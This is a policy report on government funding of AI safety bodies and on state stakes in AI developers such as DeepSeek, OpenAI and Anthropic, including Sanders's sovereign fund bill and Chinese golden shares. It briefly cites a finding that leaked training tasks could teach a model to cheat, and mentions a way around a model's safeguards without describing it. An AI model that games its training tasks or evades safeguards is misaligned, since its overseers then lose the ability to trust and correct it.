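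Congress may give CAISI more money. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* reports that a separate House draft would authorise $100 million a year until 2029. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to vote for the money separately. The 2027 budget is still unsettled, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

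Staff numbers are a better guide than money to the European AI Office's safety effort. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. Even if each of the 71 cost €150,000 a year, the total would be under €11 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

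China also has public bodies that work on AI safety. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which hosted the first main session on safety at the country's largest AI conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes another, CAICT, a state think tank that has invited companies to register for safety tests in 2026. China's total public spending on AI safety would be hard to calculate even with full accounts, because state laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab work on both safety and capability.

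### What governments ask for in return

The CHIPS Act required grant recipients to meet construction milestones, limit expansion in China, and avoid certain joint research with Chinese and other restricted organisations. It also barred them from spending the grants on buying back their own shares. Companies that asked for more than $150 million had to plan childcare for their workers and share some of their profits if these far exceeded forecasts. None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models. That makes sense for a law about factories, since a chipmaker can't know whether a developer will use its processors for safety research.

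These terms were also negotiable. When the American government took its stake in Intel, it cancelled the profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already paid the company. A government could drop safety conditions on a grant in the same way once it wanted something else from the recipient.

China's local funds mostly ask companies to invest in the region. The published details of the National AI fund's stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling cover prices and valuations. Any safety terms would probably be in shareholder agreements, which companies rarely publish. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which received another £60 million in October, exists to help British companies grow and stay in the country. HM Treasury lists safety funding under a separate heading, but individual investments could still include safety terms.

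Developers may have to test their models whether or not they take public money. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties already apply to a developer that trains such a model in a gigafactory and sells it in Europe, so a funding condition that repeated them would add little. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, which deals mostly with forbidden content. The United States has no comparable federal law, so a condition on federal money could add more there.

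### Why deadlines make safety work expensive

The financial terms of an investment can discourage safety work even if they don't mention it. Suppose a Chinese start-up sells shares to a fund for 100 million yuan and has to buy them back with 8 per cent annual interest if it doesn't list on a stock exchange within three years. The buyback would cost 126 million yuan. If the shares were then worth only 50 million, the start-up would lose 76 million.

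Now suppose that thorough safety testing would cost the start-up 10 million yuan and delay its product, lowering its chance of listing on time from 60 to 50 per cent. The extra 10 per cent chance of losing 76 million yuan adds 7.6 million to the expected cost of testing, bringing it to 17.6 million. A founder who is personally liable for the buyback would have even more reason to skip the testing.

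Revenue targets work differently, because some safety work helps sales. A hospital may refuse to buy a system that invents diagnoses or leaks patients' records, so a developer with a sales target would fix those problems first. The developer would gain much less from checking whether the system might evade human control, since few customers ask about that.

An investor that can wait ten years and doesn't demand a buyback makes it easier for a company to delay. But the company may use the extra time to train a larger model, particularly if a close rival is doing so. These terms let a developer spend more on safety, but they don't give it a reason to do so. They also matter less to the strongest developers, since a company as sought after as DeepSeek could probably refuse a buyback clause anyway.

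### The safety record of state-backed developers

Shanghai AI Lab is the best example of a state-backed developer that publishes safety work. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in July 2025 it released a plan for managing severe risks, along with test results for advanced models. It worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. But the lab is a public research institute, and it faces less commercial pressure than a company that a state fund has invested in.

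Chinese companies had a weaker record at that time. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, international promises made in 2024 on managing severe risks. DeepSeek was also missing from the second round of a similar Chinese pledge. State investors can't have caused its absence, because DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026.

In October 2026, ByteDance, which pays for its AI mostly from its own business and loans, became the first leading Chinese developer to set up a department for alignment (making a system act as people intend) and preparedness, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the department began by looking for 10 researchers. That is a tiny team for a company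 that considered spending up to $70 billion that year.

CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capability, and that companies think they would lose too much by slowing development. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community and were seeking donations to expand its work, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They also point to a problem that more staff might have caught. Two-thirds of the training tasks that Xiaomi published with one of its models leaked information through their version histories, which could teach a model to cheat instead of solving the task.

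Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, similarly describe leading Chinese developers as treating safety more as compliance than as a research priority. They also warn that the shortage of computing power may limit safety testing. If so, state money that increased the supply of chips could help safety a little, provided developers didn't use all the extra chips for training.

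Tests of the models could reveal more than staff numbers. In early 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in its headline findings that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. These results don't separate the effect of state investment from other differences between companies.

The Gulf funds offer a rough comparison, because some of them own shares in developers with very different safety reporting practices. QIA and MGX were already investors in xAI when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report. xAI published the report the following month. Anthropic was publishing detailed safety reports before QIA first bought its shares and has continued to do so. The two companies' practices probably came from their founders and staff rather than from their Gulf shareholders.

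No published study appears to compare safety spending at developers with and without state investors. Researchers would need to know how much compute and staff time each company gave to safety before and after it took state money, and few developers disclose either.

### Paying for safety

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on public funders and large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If governments applied that standard to their whole AI plans, Britain would have to almost triple its £240 million safety budget, and Canada would have to increase its safety budget 15-fold.

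A government could also make safety work a condition of funding companies. It might require a developer to reserve a tenth of its subsidised compute for safety research, or to let a public institute test each new model before release. Such conditions would cost taxpayers little. They would also apply to several competitors at once, so a careful developer would have less reason to fear that its rivals were saving time by skipping safety work.

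Companies could meet a safety spending requirement by relabeling work they already do. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses six to filter offensive answers and three to find bugs. If a fund requires it to use ten units for safety, it can count those nine and add one. A narrower definition of safety work would prevent this, but officials would have to decide which research is useful in a field where experts disagree, and keep the definition up to date. A testing requirement is easier to check, because officials only need to confirm that an outside institute got access to the model.

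Strict terms may also drive companies to other investors. The National AI fund supplied so little of DeepSeek's money that the company could easily have turned it down. Smaller developers would have to accept the terms, but they are much less likely to build a dangerous model. Safety conditions are therefore most effective when a leading developer needs something it can't easily get elsewhere, such as chips, electricity or permission to build. Canada could probably ask for more in return for subsidised computing than a sovereign wealth fund could for a small stake.

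Funding outside researchers directly avoids some of these problems, since the developer never handles the money. Britain's institute runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It also launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies including Amazon and Anthropic. Grants this small can pay for theory and experiments on modest models, but not for work that needs a large share of a frontier developer's computing power.

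Public testing can also displace private testing. If a developer expects a government institute to look for biological risks, it may move its own testers to other work. The institute then adds less to total testing than its budget pays for, though its findings may still be more credible than the developer's, because the institute gains nothing from an early release.

American companies accepted safety commitments in September 2026 without getting any money in return. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments cover the leading American developers, which grant conditions might not reach because most of them can easily do without public money. But the government has no payment to withhold if a company does only the minimum. Some of the promises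 add little, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams and outside evaluators. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards for internal controls, so companies will have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors must check.

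## Does a government that owns part of an AI company oversee it better or worse?

A government stake probably weakens oversight if it earns the government a lot of money but gives it little power over the company. OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington such a stake. A stake could strengthen oversight if it came with a right to block particular decisions and only a small share of the profits. China has used stakes like this to influence what internet companies publish, but there is no public evidence that it has used one to make AI safer.

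### China's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan himself. Tencent contributed 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the National AI fund 1 billion, about 2 per cent of the total. These details come from the American news site The Information, as relayed by 陈 (2026) in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports earlier speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round.

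Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and agree not to sell for five years. The National AI fund was reportedly the only exception. It bought shares in DeepSeek itself, can vote them, and can sell them at any time.

Company records support part of this account. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that in July the records listed the fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28 per cent and a partnership with 8.52 per cent. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, the partnership's share would cost about 30 billion, roughly what remains of the 50 billion after Liang's and the fund's contributions. But the records don't show who can vote or sell their shares, so the information about those terms comes from unnamed sources.

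A 0.28 per cent vote gives the state almost no influence over a founder with firm control. Direct ownership also gives it access to information, since Chinese law lets shareholders of a limited company read its financial reports and ask to inspect its accounts. But 陈 reports that the investors in the partnership also receive financial information, so the state's advantage over them is small.

The state invested far more in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a second round that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site 智东西, state-owned investors supplied about 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan, up from 2 per cent of the first round. The National AI fund added another billion yuan. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic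 Securities each invested 2 to 8 billion yuan.

智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) lists the 31 investors that joined a second partnership in November. The partnership now holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, and Tencent has 9.57 per cent of the partnership. If Tencent paid the 10 billion yuan it reportedly invested for that stake, the whole partnership raised about 104.5 billion, a billion less than the round raised. The other billion probably came from the National AI fund, which suggests the fund bought shares directly again.

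Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's new valuation at 615.5 billion yuan. On these figures, the National AI fund owns about 0.39 per cent of the company, and state investors together own a little under 5 per cent.

They have gained much less control than that suggests. A company that Liang controls also runs the second partnership, although it contributed only 0.0001 per cent of the capital. If the terms match those of the first round, China Mobile and the other state-owned investors in the partnership have no votes in DeepSeek. According to Jiang's source, Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek's only goal is to make its models more intelligent. An investor who wanted DeepSeek to slow down would have to persuade Liang.

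### The American proposals

In early June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public own half of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a meeting and told Sanders that he supported public equity in AI but not a 50 per cent share (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). The same week, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies and called the idea a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

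In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting a smaller share. Leading AI companies would each give 5 per cent of their equity to an American sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Morin (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation. The proposal was modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays every resident an annual dividend.

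Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes much further. It would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI, including chipmakers, data centre operators and model developers. Each would have to issue new shares until the government held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. If a company later issued more shares to employees or investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

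A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the shares entitled it to. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. Shareholders could not sue the directors for putting public safety, workers' welfare or the environment ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

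The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. It also found that the White House had released no details of its own plans by July.

There was no public sign by early December that Washington had taken shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November has made a deal with it harder. At the company's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $87.5 billion. Giving new shares away would also reduce the value of everyone else's.

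Sanders's bill has a slightly better chance of passing than it did in June, when Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said it was unlikely to get through a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump could still veto it.

### Why a part-owner might go easy on a company

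Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to act against the company over safety, competition or content. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

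Suppose the government owned 5 per cent of Anthropic and wanted to stop it from releasing a new model. If blocking the release cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the government would lose $8.75 billion on paper, nearly 800 times CAISI's annual budget.

The government already has a large financial interest in AI companies, because it takes 21 per cent of a profitable company's earnings in tax. If it also owned 5 per cent of a company that paid out all its after-tax profit, it would receive about 25 cents of each extra dollar of profit. At 50 per cent it would receive about 60 cents. A 5 per cent stake therefore adds little to the government's conflict of interest, though officials may pay more attention to a share price that falls overnight than to tax that the company might pay in five years.

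Voters' financial interest in the fund also depends on its size. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, OpenAI's $42.6 billion contribution would give each American about $6. Sanders estimates that the larger fund would initially pay about $1,000 a person. Voters might well oppose safety rules that threatened a payment of that size.

The fund would also struggle to make those payments without pushing AI companies to earn more. Paying $1,000 each to 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year. Sanders says the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would come from company dividends. He acknowledges that many AI companies don't make a profit. A commission that wanted to keep the payments going would have a strong reason to approve profitable releases.

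Zhang also worries that companies with a government shareholder would become too big to fail. Suppose lenders lend a laboratory $20 billion for a year and see a 5 per cent chance that it will go bankrupt and repay nothing. They need about $1 billion in extra interest to cover the risk. If they expect the government to step in half the times the laboratory would otherwise go bankrupt, and to see that they are repaid, they need only about $500 million. The laboratory can then build data centres more cheaply, even though the government has not paid it anything.

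This effect doesn't depend much on the size of the stake, because lenders only have to believe that politicians would be too embarrassed to let the company fail. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing AI companies, but a later Congress could pay for a rescue with other money.

Governments have a mixed record of rescuing companies. The Chinese state let Tsinghua Unigroup default even though a public university controlled it, but protected the company's main chip plant. The Trump administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines in 2026 but could not agree on a deal, and the airline closed. The government had not owned Spirit, so the airline's failure is weak evidence of whether Washington would let a company it partly owned collapse.

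A government might also protect the companies it owns from new competitors. Washington has already announced about 30 equity deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. But American Action Forum's *ai brought to you by the feds* notes that stakes in AI companies would be its first direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a government shareholder partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Protecting the incumbents would be bad for customers, but it could mean fewer companies in the race.

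### What shares let a government see and stop

Ownership could improve oversight because owners can get information and influence that outsiders can't. A director may learn about a planned training run months before a regulator does, and can question a small safety budget. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. A government that negotiates for shares can also ask for special rights without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law.

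A government doesn't need a large stake to get information, since a contract could give even a 1 per cent shareholder access to test results. But a government-appointed director would normally have to keep the company's secrets, including from regulators. The investment agreement would need to specify what the director could share and with whom.

Influencing a company through votes requires a much larger stake. Shareholders elect directors but don't usually decide when to release a model. If Sanders's fund held exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one alone. Ordinary shares can also carry little voting power. Anthropic's founders hold most of its votes on shareholder matters, so the US government could buy 5 per cent of the company on the stock market and have almost no influence. Sanders's bill is meant to avoid this by giving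 the fund half of every class of shares, including those with special voting rights.

The commission would be well placed to arrange a joint slowdown, because it would own half of every leading American developer. In Gan's model, a rule that binds all the leading laboratories slows the race considerably. But Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct. This ban protects customers from price-fixing, but the companies' lawyers could argue that it also rules out a joint pause. The commission could probably still ask each developer separately to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

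Ownership is also probably no easier to achieve than regulation. Washington could negotiate a stake without going through Congress, as it did with Intel, but a company has little reason to sell a veto over its most important products. Taking half of every large AI company by force would require a new law, and a Congress willing to pass it could presumably pass a strict safety law instead.

Governments can get many of the same powers without owning shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the American government secured a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, though it owned none of the company, after officials learned of a possible way around the model's safeguards. An executive order also created a voluntary process that gives officials access to advanced models before release. In China, the article argues, the state can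 use licences, data rules, procurement and its influence over computing power to steer developers without taking them over.

More government control does not always make an AI company safer, either. In early 2026 the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If the government had held enough votes, it could have tried to replace the directors who supported those limits.

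Zhang thinks China's investment in DeepSeek is a way to steer the company towards Chinese chips. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend processors, which could persuade other developers to use the processors. But DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, before the National AI fund became a shareholder. Beijing may have encouraged the work by other means, so the stake looks more like a sign of an existing relationship than the source of the state's influence.

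### Evidence from utilities and golden shares

Public utilities are one test of whether governments are lenient towards what they own. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how public and private facilities complied with American laws on clean air and safe drinking water. Publicly owned facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did.

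This supports Zhang's worry, but profit is probably not the reason. A town that runs a waterworks can complain about a regulator through political channels, and a fine mostly takes money from local taxpayers or customers. The regulator is also usually separate from the town, so it does not gain when the waterworks makes money. If the federal government owned 5 per cent of an AI company, private owners would still bear most of a fine. The comparison applies best to political influence, because the company could ask the Treasury, as a shareholder, to intervene.

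The higher rate of violations may also come mainly from political pressure to keep costs down, rather than from lenient regulators. A town council that doesn't want to raise water bills, for example, may put off repairs. Politicians who had promised voters an AI dividend could face similar pressure to spend less, including on safety work.

China's "golden shares", small holdings with special rights such as a board seat or a veto, are closer to the case for ownership. In 2020 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, for about 10.7 million yuan. Weibo told investors that the holding came with the right to appoint a director and to veto some decisions on content and future funding. In 2021 an entity linked to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator oversees, took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and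 one of its three board seats.

The state could gain very little money from these two stakes, so it had little financial reason to regulate either company leniently. It could use the stakes to influence what people read and watch. ByteDance has said its golden share is a licensing requirement for its Chinese news and video services and has no bearing on TikTok. None of this involved testing AI models for dangerous abilities or slowing their development. It is hard to know how much the shares added, because the regulator could already fine a company or remove its apps from app stores.

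The United States also has a golden share. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) notes that Washington required one before it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary threatened to use it in September 2025, when US Steel planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, and the company dropped the plan. A veto can change a company's decision, but here the threat protected jobs. An official with a veto over an AI company might use it to keep a data centre open rather than to delay a dangerous model.

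### Separating the money from the power

Whether a fund only collects dividends or also votes matters more than its size alone.

| Stake | Share of the gains | Power over the company | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | No special powers reported | Slightly weaker |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, and board seats | More control, but a strong reason to protect profits |
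| National AI fund in DeepSeek | About 0.39% | Too few votes to matter | Very little |
| Other state investors in DeepSeek | About 4.5% | Probably no votes | Slightly weaker |
| Golden share in a Chinese internet company | 1% of a subsidiary | A director, and sometimes a veto | Stronger on matters the veto covers |

A fund that only collects dividends gives the government a reason to want high profits, but no new way to restrain the company. Its supporters could reply that the public would at least share the gains if AI made many workers poorer. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. A fund with voting shares can use its votes to restrain the company, but voters and politicians may want it to use them to increase payouts instead.

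Diversification would reduce the conflict. Norway's oil fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies, and Zuckerman puts its share of the European stock market at more than 2 per cent. If an American fund accepted AI shares and gradually exchanged them for a similarly broad portfolio, its income would no longer depend mainly on a few AI laboratories. The fund would also own shares in banks, hospitals and manufacturers that could lose money in a serious AI accident. Sanders's fund could not diversify this way because it would have to keep its AI shares.

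The government could then let a regulator that owned no shares veto dangerous releases. Someone would still have to appoint the regulator and protect it from political pressure, but the regulator would not lose money if OpenAI's share price fell.
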